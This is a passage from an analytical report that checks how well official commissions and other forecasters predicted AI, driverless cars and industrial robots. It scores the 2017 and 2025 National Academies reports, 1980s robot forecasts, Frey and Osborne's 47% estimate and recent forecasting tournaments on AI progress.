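The committee gave no numbers, but it is possible to test whether sorting the developments into "likely" and "less likely" improved its forecasts. Suppose it meant 70% for each of the six and 30% for each of the three. (The first figure is within the US intelligence agencies' range for "likely". The second is a guess.) If the verdicts stand until the deadline and a partly met forecast counts as a success, the average Brier score is

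(6 × 0.09 + 2 × 0.49 + 1 × 0.09) ÷ 9 ≈ 0.18

If a partly met forecast counts as a failure, the score is

(4 × 0.09 + 2 × 0.49 + 2 × 0.49 + 1 × 0.09) ÷ 9 ≈ 0.27

A coin flip scores 0.25, so the committee did either somewhat better or slightly worse than chance. Giving all nine developments a 70% chance would have scored 0.13 on the first count and 0.22 on the second, so the committee's ranking made its forecasts worse on both counts. This is weak evidence about the members' general judgement, because there were only nine forecasts and those about language probably all depended on the same breakthrough.

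The ranking was also more sensible than it looks. The committee judged a modest claim about cars ("more widespread") to be more likely than an ambitious claim about reading ("human-level"). It put a similarly modest claim about reading, that the gap would narrow, on its "likely" list. A fairer comparison for human-level reading is the equally ambitious claim about vehicles that the committee made in its summary.

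### Bolder wording in the summary

Busy officials often read only the summary of a report. In this one, the National Academies used firmer language than in chapter 2.

| Subject | Chapter 2 | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicles | "Possibly significant impacts, such as decreased demand for drivers" | "Ultimately reducing the need for human taxi drivers and long-haul truckers" |
| Machine perception | "Potentially leading to significantly improved abilities" | "Likely leading to superhuman competencies" |
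| Translating telephones | "Might advance" to widespread use | "Will probably improve" to routine use |
| Teaching by instruction | Less likely, with a "truly dramatic effect" | Not among the technology forecasts |
| Human-level reading | Less likely, with a "dramatic" impact | Not among the technology forecasts |

In the summary's account of technology, the committee described a threat to the jobs of taxi drivers and truckers. It also predicted that computers would keep getting better at extracting information from text, with possible effects on paralegals, but it left out the possibility that computers might read as well as people. The committee dropped its three least certain forecasts from the summary, which is a natural way to shorten a document, but two of them turned out to matter more than anything it kept.

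The forecast about truckers has no date beyond "ultimately", so it can't fail.

### Imagination or probability?

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell chaired both this committee and the one behind the follow-up report, which the National Academies released in November 2024 and dated 2025. The second committee acknowledged the first one's errors in its introduction, writing that the emergence and adoption of large language models "outpaced expectations", while the road to fully autonomous vehicles had "proved lengthier than anticipated".

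The first committee may never have thought of such systems, or it may have thought of them but underestimated their likelihood. Most of the evidence points to the second explanation. The committee mentioned human-level reading and teaching by instruction. It also gave an example of an unanticipated disruption, "an unexpected breakthrough in AI algorithms" that would make a type of knowledge work straightforward to automate. In its findings, the National Academies named both self-driving cars and conversational AI agents as early technologies likely to have a strong influence over the coming decade.

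But the committee's nine developments left out writing essays and drawing pictures, though they included reading, translating and listening. The committee said people were still better at creative reasoning, and advised workers to rely more on creativity. It also treated translation, text reading, work-flow automation and teaching by instruction as separate developments with separate prospects, though a single kind of model would deliver all of them.

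Treating these advances as separate affects the estimated chance of getting them together. If human-level reading and teaching by instruction each had a 20% chance and were independent, the chance of getting both would be 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If one breakthrough would deliver both, and nothing else would deliver either, the chance would be 20%. A committee can get each forecast roughly right and still badly underestimate the chance that several advances arrive together, the outcome that would most affect office workers.

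The committee's method contributed to the error. It projected from technologies that already existed in research laboratories or leading companies, because inventions can take many years to come into wide use. The automation commission of 1966 had reasoned similarly. In 2016 Uber was testing self-driving cars on public streets in Pittsburgh, but no comparable prototype of a general language model existed when the committee reported. ChatGPT was released about five and a half years after the transformer was published, compared with the average of 14 years that Frank Lynn had found for innovations after 1945.

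The committee also underestimated how much data would be available for training. It described machine learning mainly as learning from paired examples, such as medical records matched with the treatments that worked, which people usually have to prepare slowly by hand. It warned that access to data would limit progress and that unstructured text was hard for computers to interpret. A language model avoids much of this problem because it learns by predicting the next word, so ordinary text supplies the right answers without anyone labelling it. In the follow-up report, the National Academies compare ImageNet, a collection of about a million hand-labelled pictures that led to major advances in computer vision, with the roughly one trillion sequences of text used to train recent language models.

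The 2017 committee saw a reason to doubt machines that act in the physical world. It noted that a program could master the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself, but that this method works only where a near-perfect simulation is feasible, and nobody can perfectly simulate a bicycle hitting a rock. The committee didn't apply this point to self-driving cars, even though they share the road with bicycles.

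The study also proposed remedies for its own weaknesses, including an index of AI progress and a standing panel of technical experts who would make regular forecasts, as panels of economists do. The index would track speech recognition, robot dexterity and the ability to hold a conversation, among other things. It might well have shown the improvement in language models before the public noticed.

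### The follow-up report on AI's abilities

The second committee was more cautious. It joked that it did "not claim greater foresight than Aristotle", who thought that self-moving shuttles would remove the need for slaves. Instead of a ranked list, the National Academies offered three scenarios for the next 5 to 15 years:

- **Further polarisation:** AI takes over more middle-skill work and first drafts, while the most capable experts become more valuable.
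- **The elimination of expertise:** machines outcompete people in essentially every field, and the value of human labour falls to near zero.
- **The return of mass expertise:** AI lets people with less training do more expert work, as nurse practitioners now make diagnoses that only doctors used to make.

The committee gave no probabilities for the polarisation scenario or the return of mass expertise. It called wide AI superiority "unlikely in the near future" because it expected that robots would not be able to do many hands-on jobs cheaply for many years, ageing countries would be short of workers, and people would invent new kinds of work.

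Only the first of these is about what AI can do. A shortage of workers may keep people employed even if machines outperform them. A scorer should therefore split the forecast into a claim about capability and a claim about jobs. If "near future" means five years from publication, both remain open until late 2029. So far the committee is right about both, since people still do most physical work and most people still have jobs.

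Its forecasts for office work have been less consistently accurate. The committee thought AI would soon equal or exceed people at writing business and legal documents, summarising research and preparing presentations. This was a good forecast, and it was already partly true in 2023, when GPT-4 scored above the 80th percentile on the American bar exam. The committee put air traffic control on the same list, but human controllers still do that job.

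The report's view that human expertise would remain essential at the frontier of every field, while AI handled a growing share of conventional cases, is more doubtful. In May 2025, six months after the report came out, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaEvolve system had found a way to multiply certain 4 × 4 matrices in 48 steps, one fewer than the best general method known since 1969. Later models have gone considerably further in mathematics. Mathematicians still choose many of the problems and explain the results, but calling human expertise essential now looks too strong in at least this field.

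The committee expected slower progress in robotics than in language. It reasoned that driverless cars had already taken longer than their makers promised, and that driving takes far less dexterity than plumbing or helping an old person bathe. The forecast has held up reasonably well. When the company 1X began taking orders for a household robot in October 2025, it planned to have remote operators guide the machine through chores it had not learned. Robots are doing better in warehouses, as the committee expected.

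The committee hedged by adding that language models might speed up robotics. It called this a "significant possibility" in its chapter on the technology but "some possibility" in the summary, which this time was more cautious. If household robots suddenly improve before 2030, the committee's score will depend partly on which phrase is used.

### Productivity

The second committee found that AI's effect on economy-wide productivity was still minimal, but thought significant effects were likely in the coming decade. It cited estimates that growth in American gross domestic product could double, from about 1.4% a year to 3%. It probably meant growth in productivity, because gross domestic product was already growing by nearly 3% a year in 2023 and 2024.

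Bloomberg Law then overstated the forecast in an article headlined *AI Could Double Productivity Within Decade, Top Researchers Say* (2025). Doubling the growth rate is a far smaller change than doubling productivity. Growth of 3% a year raises productivity by 34% over ten years, compared with 15% at the old rate. Doubling productivity in ten years would take growth of about 7.2% a year.

The latest figures are encouraging but ambiguous. American productivity outside farming rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, a little under halfway from 1.4% to 3%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In the third quarter alone, it grew at an annual rate of 3.6% (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026).

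An optimist can point out that growth of 2.1% is well above the average of about 1.5% between 2007 and 2019, and that most of the improvement came from outside manufacturing, in industries where people do more of the office work that language models can help with. Manufacturing productivity grew at a rate of only 0.3% in the third quarter.

Sceptics can argue that growth has only returned to normal, since 2.1% is also roughly the American average since 1947. They have the better case for now, because quarterly figures are volatile and productivity can rise for reasons unrelated to AI. A few more years at 3% would be hard to explain as a return to normal, but growth of 2% wouldn't show that AI had done much. The committee's word "significant" also needs a numerical threshold before 2034. A reasonable rule might require average growth at least half a percentage point above the rate from 2007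 to 2019, along with separate evidence that AI caused the increase.

### White-collar jobs

The second committee wrote when unemployment was very low, and it declined to predict whether AI would reduce the total demand for workers. If demand did fall, the committee expected lower pay more than fewer jobs. Two years later, the most worrying evidence concerns people trying to get their first office job.

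*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two American organisations that study or promote employment. The researchers found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 implies, a shortfall of about 4.5%. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that employers were holding back on hiring more than they were laying people off.

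New graduates show a similar pattern. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that among those whose subjects were most exposed to AI, employment initially fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) reported that computer science graduates were among those facing a job market as tough as in a major recession.

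AI may now be doing the routine work that firms used to give to beginners. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, but the share hardly changed in the economy as a whole. This fits the polarisation scenario, in which a machine writes the first draft and an experienced person corrects it. Jobs outside offices kept growing, which fits the committee's suggestion that AI might raise the value of hands-on work.

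AI may instead have arrived during a slump that had other causes. The Burning Glass researchers themselves mention higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom during the pandemic. The timing supports this for the early part of the decline, because ChatGPT was only five months old in April 2023 and few firms had reorganised their work around it. The result also depends on the choice of trend, as it did for the 1966 projections. All4Ed (2026), an education advocacy group, cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland commentary in which Alexander Cline and Barış Kaymak traced young graduates' shrinking advantage in the job market to a decline in their job-finding rate that began decades ago.

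That long decline can't easily explain why graduates in the most exposed subjects did worse than others, but a bust in technology hiring could, because many of them studied computing. AI probably caused part of the recent damage to beginners' prospects, but nobody has shown that it accounts for most of the 1.5 million missing jobs. A better test would be whether firms start hiring beginners again when interest rates fall, and whether hiring also drops in exposed occupations that had no pandemic boom.

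## Do commissions overrate robots and vehicles and underrate software?

Driverless cars arrived later than the 2017 American academy committee expected, and language models came sooner. Many people suspect that official panels regularly overrate embodied technology and underrate software-driven technology. Embodied technology must sense and act in the physical world, while software-driven technology gets new abilities from programs, data or trained models and can spread through devices people already own.

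A testable version of the suspicion is that most wrong official forecasts of embodied technology are too early, while most wrong official forecasts of software are too late or leave out the main development. This concerns only the direction of the errors, so panels could be right about software most of the time without refuting it. It is false if either group of errors divides evenly or leans the other way.

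### Counting the cases

In the table below, "too early" means officials expected something sooner than it came, and "too late" means they dismissed something, or called it less likely, and it came anyway. "Missed" means a panel left out the main development in its field.

The count excludes claims that are still open or only partly met. It also excludes forecasts of total employment, because they concern both kinds of technology. Bets on the wrong technology, such as Nora and Minc's bet on satellites, are excluded because they weren't errors of timing.

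| Case | Kind | Too early | Right | Too late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US automated highways | Embodied | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Japan's driving roadmaps and targets | Embodied | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Britain's aim for 2021 | Embodied | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Academy committee of 2017, on vehicles | Embodied | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All embodied | | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| ALPAC, 1966 | Software | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
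| Speech study group, 1971 | Software | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lighthill, 1973 | Software | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Nora and Minc, 1978 | Software | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Institute for the Future, 1982 | Software | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Théry, 1994 | Software | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| National Research Council, 1994 | Software | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Japan's 2010 survey, on AI | Software | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Academy committee of 2017, on software | Software | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
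| House of Lords committee, 2018 | Software | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| US security commission on AI, 2021 | Software | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All software | | 1 | 12 | 5 | 3 |

The commissions' errors fit the hypothesis that they overrate robots and vehicles and underrate software. All five errors about robots and vehicles were forecasts that came too early, while eight of the nine errors about software were underestimates or omissions. Commissions were still right about software more often than not, so they do have some understanding of it.

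This result depends on debatable choices about what to count. Four official inquiries between 1966 and 1987 concluded that automation would not cause mass unemployment. If those conclusions count as forecasts about factory machinery, the embodied total becomes five forecasts that were too early and seven that were right. No commission before 1994 described the services that outsiders would build on an open internet, and counting those omissions would add as many as four misses to the software total.

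A more serious problem is that all five errors about robots and vehicles in the table concern self-driving vehicles, and three of them come from Japan. The five therefore count as perhaps two or three independent cases.

### Industrial robots in the 1980s

American forecasts of industrial robots from the early 1980s allow another test. These robots were programmable arms that welded, painted or moved parts, usually for carmakers. *Human Resource Implications of Robotics* (Hunt and Hunt, 1983) estimated that American factories had about 7,000 robots at the end of 1982 and would have 50,000 to 100,000 by 1990. The study is a borderline official one, because a Michigan state committee asked a private research institute to study the state's labour market and the institute then extended the work to the whole country.

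Hunt and Hunt were sceptics for their time. They ridiculed a forecast of 1.5 million robot technicians by 1990, which was more than all the engineering and science technicians then working in the United States. They also collected five forecasts that were more serious, from the robot makers' trade association, two investment analysts, a Delphi survey mostly of companies using robots, and Joseph Engelberger, president of the leading American robot maker.

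In September 1991 the trade association put the actual number at 37,000, according to the Associated Press's *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race* (1991). The number at the end of 1990 was probably a little lower.

| Forecast | US robots in 1990 | Multiple of 37,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt and Hunt, low | 50,000 | 1.4 |
| Hunt and Hunt, high | 100,000 | 2.7 |
| Trade association | 75,000–100,000 | 2.0–2.7 |
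| Two investment analysts | About 94,000 and 122,000 | 2.5 and 3.3 |
| Delphi survey | 150,000 | 4.1 |
| Engelberger | 150,000 | 4.1 |
| Baseline: growth of programmed machine tools | 23,000 | 0.6 |

Everybody was too high, including the sceptics. The baseline in the last row comes from figures that Hunt and Hunt printed themselves. To show that factory equipment spreads slowly, they listed the number of numerically controlled machine tools, which cut metal by following a program, in American factories each year. There were 8,100 in 1965 and 26,700 eight years later. The same growth from 7,000 robots gives

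7,000 × (26,700 ÷ 8,100) ≈ 23,000

The estimate from the analogy is about 14,000 too low. Hunt and Hunt's own forecasts ranged from 13,000 to 63,000 too high, so the analogy did about as well as their lowest forecast and much better than the others. They had used the analogy to argue against the hype, but they didn't base their forecasts on it.

They did explain why such forecasts go wrong. Starting from so few robots, growth of 30% a year would give about 55,000 by 1990, and growth of 40% about 100,000. The actual rate was roughly 23%. Their low forecast assumed economic growth of 2% a year after inflation and their high one 3.5%, but the American economy grew by about 4% a year between 1982 and 1990, so a weak economy doesn't explain the error.

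The forecasts were too early, but not absurd. American factories had 53,000 robots by 1995 (WardsAuto, *Record robot sales*, 1995), so they reached the bottom of Hunt and Hunt's range about four years late. By 2012 they had 225,000 (Tobe, *2012 record year for US robot industry*, 2013).

Hunt and Hunt also expected robots to create 32,000 to 64,000 jobs by 1990, some of them in robot manufacturing, which employed about 2,000 people when they wrote. The Commerce Department's *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry* found that the surviving American producers employed only 1,345 people in 1989. By then imports supplied at least 63% of the American market.

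The Office of Technology Assessment's *Computerized Manufacturing Automation* (1984) has a better record. Staff at the office, a research agency of Congress, wrote the study with help from an outside advisory panel. They repeated existing estimates of 50,000 to 150,000 robots by 1990 but warned that these depended on a strong economy. They correctly predicted that factories without production workers would remain "only a remote possibility" for at least ten to fifteen years, and that automation would not cause massive changes in national employment during the 1980s.

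Adding Hunt and Hunt's robot numbers and the office's judgement about factories brings the total for embodied technology to six forecasts that were too early and four that were right. That total no longer depends on cars alone.

### Evidence against the pattern

The systematic reviews offer little direct support for the hypothesis. Fye et al. tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only method and time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. That result doesn't show whether forecasts about robots and software tended to err in different directions.

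Albright found in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* that about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's computing and communication forecasts were right, but this doesn't settle the matter either. Kahn and Wiener listed only things they expected to happen, so the roughly 20% that failed overestimated software and networks. Such lists make any technology look overrated unless somebody also checks what they left out.

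Japan provides a clear official counterexample. In 1981 a committee working for its industry ministry proposed a "fifth generation" of computers that would converse in ordinary language and translate within about a decade. The ministry funded the programme from 1982, but ten years later its computers could do little of this. Adding that forecast to the table would raise the number of early software errors from one to two, out of ten.

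The agencies that paid for machine translation in the 1950s also expected too much, as did the researchers who told Lighthill that an all-purpose machine intelligence would arrive in the 1980s. For much of the twentieth century, when forecasts about language software were wrong, they were usually too optimistic. ALPAC and Lighthill look good partly because their task was to judge other people's enthusiasm.

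### Why forecasts might lean this way

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec described what is now called Moravec's paradox: it was fairly easy to make a computer match an adult at draughts or an intelligence test, but very hard to make one match a one-year-old at perception and movement. He argued that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to perfect seeing and moving, so people do both without effort and don't notice how difficult they are, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard. A panel that judges a task by how hard it feels would therefore expect robots too early and reasoning programs too late.

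The robots of the 1980s fit this explanation fairly well. A typical arm could return to the same position on every cycle to within about 0.005 inches, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, but it was much less reliable at reaching a point it had not visited before. Researchers were still working on better grippers, vision and touch. Hunt and Hunt reported that General Motors nevertheless planned to go from 17 assembly robots in 1980 to 5,000 in 1990.

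But Moravec's paradox implies that perception should be as hard for machines as movement, and trained models now recognise speech and images very well, while using hands has proved harder. The paradox had also been famous for decades when Britain and Japan set their dates for driverless cars, so it can't explain why officials failed to allow for it.

Demonstrations may also mislead panels. Attendance at a robot trade show in Detroit in March 1982 beat even the most optimistic projections, but that same month a trade journal reported that the industry was short of orders. A convoy of driverless Buicks near San Diego impressed visitors in 1997 but did not bring automated highways any closer. However, IBM and Georgetown University's 1954 software demonstration was just as misleading. Demonstrations can explain why people expect too much of a technology, but not why they would do so more often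 with robots than with software.

The slow replacement of equipment is a better explanation. A robot for loading a machine cost about $55,000 in the early 1980s, but the complete installation cost $125,000, because the buyer also needed conveyors, tooling, controls and a rearranged factory. In a welding line with twelve robots, the robots accounted for $850,000 of the $2.5 million cost. The Commerce Department also said that the old machinery in many American factories didn't work well with robots.

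Théry's fibre network was neither a robot nor a vehicle, but it came late for a similar reason. France already had copper telephone wires. His case suggests that panels should focus more on how much existing equipment a technology has to replace than on whether it is embodied. ChatGPT spread quickly because its users already had computers and phones.

Some software spreads more slowly than ChatGPT did. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that software "typically takes 20 years or more to scale up", because many firms wait to see whether it works for others or don't want to change how they work. His example is Linux, a free operating system begun in 1991, which Microsoft did not adopt until 2012. This delay affects a program that a bank must build into its accounts much more than a chatbot that anyone can open in a browser.

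The need to prove safety explains part of the delay in self-driving cars, which share the road with people who never agreed to take part in a trial. It explains little of the delay in factory robots. In the installation that cost $125,000, guard rails and other safety devices came to about $5,000, or 4%, yet the robot forecasts for 1990 were still much too high. A technology can therefore arrive late without a long argument over safety.

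Panels may have underrated software because they usually list abilities and estimate when each will arrive, as the 2017 committee did, so they can miss a single general method that delivers several at once. They misjudged the open internet in a similar way. The problem isn't specific to software, and panels could also underrate robots if a general method for controlling them appeared.

### Other explanations

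The pattern may come partly from comparing different kinds of forecast. Most of the errors about robots and vehicles concern deployment, while most of the underestimates of software concern capability. Britain's date for driverless cars, for example, would have been about right if it had referred only to capability.

The robot forecasts show the same problem more clearly. Japan had 176,000 industrial robots in 1991, nearly five times the American number. The robots could evidently do useful work, but American firms had less reason to buy them. The Commerce Department pointed out that unskilled and semi-skilled labour was plentiful in the United States and cheaper than robots, whereas Japan, Sweden and West Germany were short of workers. The Delphi survey's forecast of 150,000 robots would have been reasonable for Japan.

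Hunt and Hunt also saw this difficulty, but they still overestimated how many robots industry would buy. They thought ignorance of existing robots would hold back American firms more than any lack of better ones, and they quoted the chairman of a robot company, who said industry couldn't readily absorb the technology it already had.

Another explanation is that promoters made most of the forecasts about robots and vehicles, while outsiders made many of those about software. Britain and Japan named dates for driverless cars partly to encourage an industry. ALPAC and Lighthill had to decide whether a field deserved public money. The fifth-generation programme fits this explanation well, because its planners were promoting software and expected too much of it. Hunt and Hunt fit it badly, because they were not promoting robots. The difference between promoters and reviewers probably explains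 much of the pattern, but not all of it.

The time horizon might also matter. Roy Amara, who chaired the advisory panel for the 1984 study of manufacturing, is often credited with saying that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. The robot forecasts fit the first half of that remark, but the recent software errors don't fit it, because language models surprised the House of Lords committee and the American security commission within five years.

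Like the errors about robots and vehicles, the software errors are not independent, which makes them weaker evidence. Four of the eight underestimates and omissions concern large language models, and a fifth concerns AI in general. If language models had stalled in 2020, the 2017 committee's caution about human-level reading would now look sensible, and most of the evidence that commissions underrate software would disappear.

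Hindsight makes that problem worse. Since ChatGPT became famous, people have checked old reports to see which ones failed to mention it. Few have checked the same reports for small, cheap drones, an embodied technology that has changed warfare since 2022. If the panels overlooked drones too, the "missed" column shows zero for embodied technology only because nobody checked.

### Are robots catching up?

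Robotics has begun to use the same general methods as language software. In March 2025 Google DeepMind introduced a version of its Gemini model that controls robot arms. A month later the American company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, although it made mistakes. A single model that can work in an unfamiliar kitchen is a real change from the time when engineers had to program each movement for each task.

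Analysts estimate that only 10,000 to 20,000 humanoid robots were shipped worldwide in 2025, compared with more than half a million conventional industrial robots a year. Figure, an American company, reported in November 2025 that its humanoids had spent about eleven months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, loading metal parts for welding. Humanoids may eventually do this work more flexibly, but in 1983 Hunt and Hunt had already listed picking up parts and putting them down among the proven uses of robots.

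In late 2026, general-purpose robots still seem to be mostly in trials and early sales, but driverless taxis are further along. Waymo's recent growth shows that a physical technology can spread quickly once it works, and it makes the 2017 committee's forecast about vehicles look better than it did three years ago.

The academy committee of 2025 expected it to be many years before robots could do many hands-on jobs cheaply. If they can do so before the end of 2029, that will be the first clear case in this report of an official panel expecting an embodied technology too late. Japan's goal for driverless services in fiscal 2027 will test the older, opposite error of expecting such technology too early.

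The claim that official forecasts have overrated robots and vehicles is moderately strong. It holds for driverless vehicles in three countries and for American factory robots, and there is no clear case of underrating. The odds are perhaps two to one that the next official date for widespread use of a robot will prove too early. The claim that commissions underrate software is weaker, because much of the evidence comes from one breakthrough and Japan's fifth-generation programme contradicts it. It doesn't justify making every official software date earlier, but it is a good reason to suspect that the panel's list omits the most important development.

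## Do commissions forecast worse than other sources?

Nobody seems to have asked an official commission and another group of forecasters the same questions at the same time, so a direct comparison is impossible. Partial comparisons suggest that commissions forecast technology about as well as most other people do, but more vaguely. Academics, trained forecasters and the public have mostly underestimated AI progress since 2022. Enthusiasts have come closest, but similarly enthusiastic people were badly wrong about AI for much of the twentieth century.

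### Frey and Osborne's 47%

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, made the best-known academic forecast of automation. In a paper circulated in 2013 and published in 2017, they estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk.

Frey and Osborne began with 70 occupations, which they and other researchers labelled by hand as automatable or not. They trained a statistical model on those labels, using features such as how much dexterity, originality or persuasion a job requires, and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. They called occupations above 70% "high risk", and 47% of American workers were in those occupations.

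A probability of 97% therefore means roughly a 97% chance, according to the model, that an occupation belongs with the ones the researchers had marked as automatable. It is a forecast of what machines will be able to do in "perhaps a decade or two", not of how many firms will buy them or how many people will lose their jobs. But Frey and Osborne also wrote that computers would probably replace workers in these occupations "relatively soon", so readers had some reason to expect job losses.

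In their 2025 report, the National Academies checked Frey and Osborne's estimates for accounting, bookkeeping, payroll and tax preparation jobs, which had each been given at least a 97% probability of automation. Employment in this group grew by 19% in the seven years after the estimates were published, and it doubled from 0.6 million to 1.2 million between 1990 and 2024. If 97% is read as the chance that the group would shrink, the forecast has a Brier score of 0.94, where 1 is the worst possible.

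The figures in this check appear to count everyone who works at accounting and payroll firms, including receptionists, and to leave out bookkeepers who work elsewhere, such as those at hospitals. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.5 million bookkeeping and accounting clerks in 2023, slightly fewer than ten years earlier. These occupations clearly haven't collapsed, but the 19% growth figure probably makes them look healthier than they are.

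Employment can grow even where automation works, because it depends on how much people buy as well as on how long the work takes. In an invented example, if software cuts the hours needed for a tax return by 40%, and lower prices and a growing economy double the number of returns people pay for, employment becomes 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times what it was.

In December 2016 the White House printed the 47% figure beside an estimate of 9% from researchers at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The researchers had assessed the tasks within individual jobs instead of whole occupations. A range from 9% to 47% is not much use to a minister, but it reflected what was known at the time better than either number alone.

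### A university panel and a magazine

The closest private equivalent of an academy committee is a task force that the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set up in 2018. In its report, *The Work of the Future*, Autor, Mindell and Reynolds (2020) looked back at the expectations of 2017, when a New Yorker cover showed robots walking to work past a human beggar. They found that robots, AI and self-driving vehicles had since "advanced remarkably", but that companies had pushed back their deadlines and the labour market looked much the same. New inventions often took decades to affect the workforce, and the largest effects they found came from the internet, mobile phones and cloud computing.

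That was a fair judgment of the hype of 2017, but the task force published it only two years before ChatGPT. A private panel from one of the world's best engineering universities expected slow change, much as the official committees did. The task force also forecast that industrialised countries would have more job openings than workers over the next two decades, which can't be settled until 2040. David Autor served on both the task force and the 2025 academy committee, so any agreement between them isn't independent evidence.

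Magazine editors have an easier job than a commission, because they can pick exciting technologies without saying when or how they will matter. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examines the lists of breakthroughs in MIT's magazine Technology Review. The first list, in 2001, included natural language processing, which now looks prescient, and flexible transistors, which don't yet matter much to most people. The early lists left out the smartphone.

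### Forecasters who gave numbers

Some private groups do ask for dates and probabilities. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a research organisation, ran a tournament on threats to humanity for 169 people. Some were experts in the subjects, and others were "superforecasters", who had the best records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the first 38 of 172 questions to resolve. On AI, both groups had given low probabilities to what happened:

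| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each of these is a yes-or-no forecast, the experts' Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Assigning a 50% probability every time would have scored 0.25.

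Over all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, so the experts' lead on AI doesn't show that they were better forecasters. On climate technology the experts were further off. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts may expect faster progress in their own fields, which would have made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen. Both groups underestimated progress in software and overestimated it in physical equipment, as official panels have tended to do.

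Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has put new questions every month to computer scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy experts and superforecasters. In late 2025 the panel's median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14% of the problems in a hard programming test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five.

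In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with the results. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd is one of the panel's forecasters, and his own forecasts were among those he scored.

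Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a different group, 421 volunteers who mostly expected very rapid progress. Their forecasts were close to the actual results on most technical tests, but they predicted about half the revenue that AI companies earned.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time (median expert, spring 2026) | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
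| Score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test (Todd, August 2025) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| The same test (volunteers, about the start of 2025) | 40% by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (volunteers) | $16 billion by the end of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
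| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem (volunteers) | 2% by the end of 2025 | About 0.6% |

The ranking of company leaders depends heavily on the scoring rule. Todd suggests that somebody who heard "six months" and assumed six to 18 months would have done well. Mullins's rule for long-term forecasts would count a six-month prediction as correct only if the event arrived after roughly four to eight months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) applies strict deadlines to famous predictions and counts one success among the five settled so far. The misses include Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The ledger picks the "loudest" predictions, which are probably worse than average.

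A deliberately aggressive forecast can still be useful if the size of its error is known. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very fast AI progress and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had described. They later revised that figure to about 75%. At those rates, a year of predicted progress takes 16 to 18 months.

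### Trend lines

In the 2022 tournament, two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue", did better than most individual forecasters. Combining the forecasts helped a lot, but the group's median still didn't beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen. Official panels that predicted no mass unemployment looked good for the same reason.

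Forecasters who extend a trend line must still judge where to start it. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd recalls that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, and they underestimated how fast AI would progress.

### Which comparisons are fair?

A fair comparison needs forecasts of the same question, made on the same date, with the same horizon and the same rule for resolution. Someone who forecast in 2025 how an AI model would score in mathematics knew far more than a tournament entrant in 2022. A commission's forecast about jobs in 2035 can't be fairly compared with a forecast of a test score for the following December. No ranking of AI forecasters allows a fair comparison with official commissions, because the commissions didn't answer the same questions.

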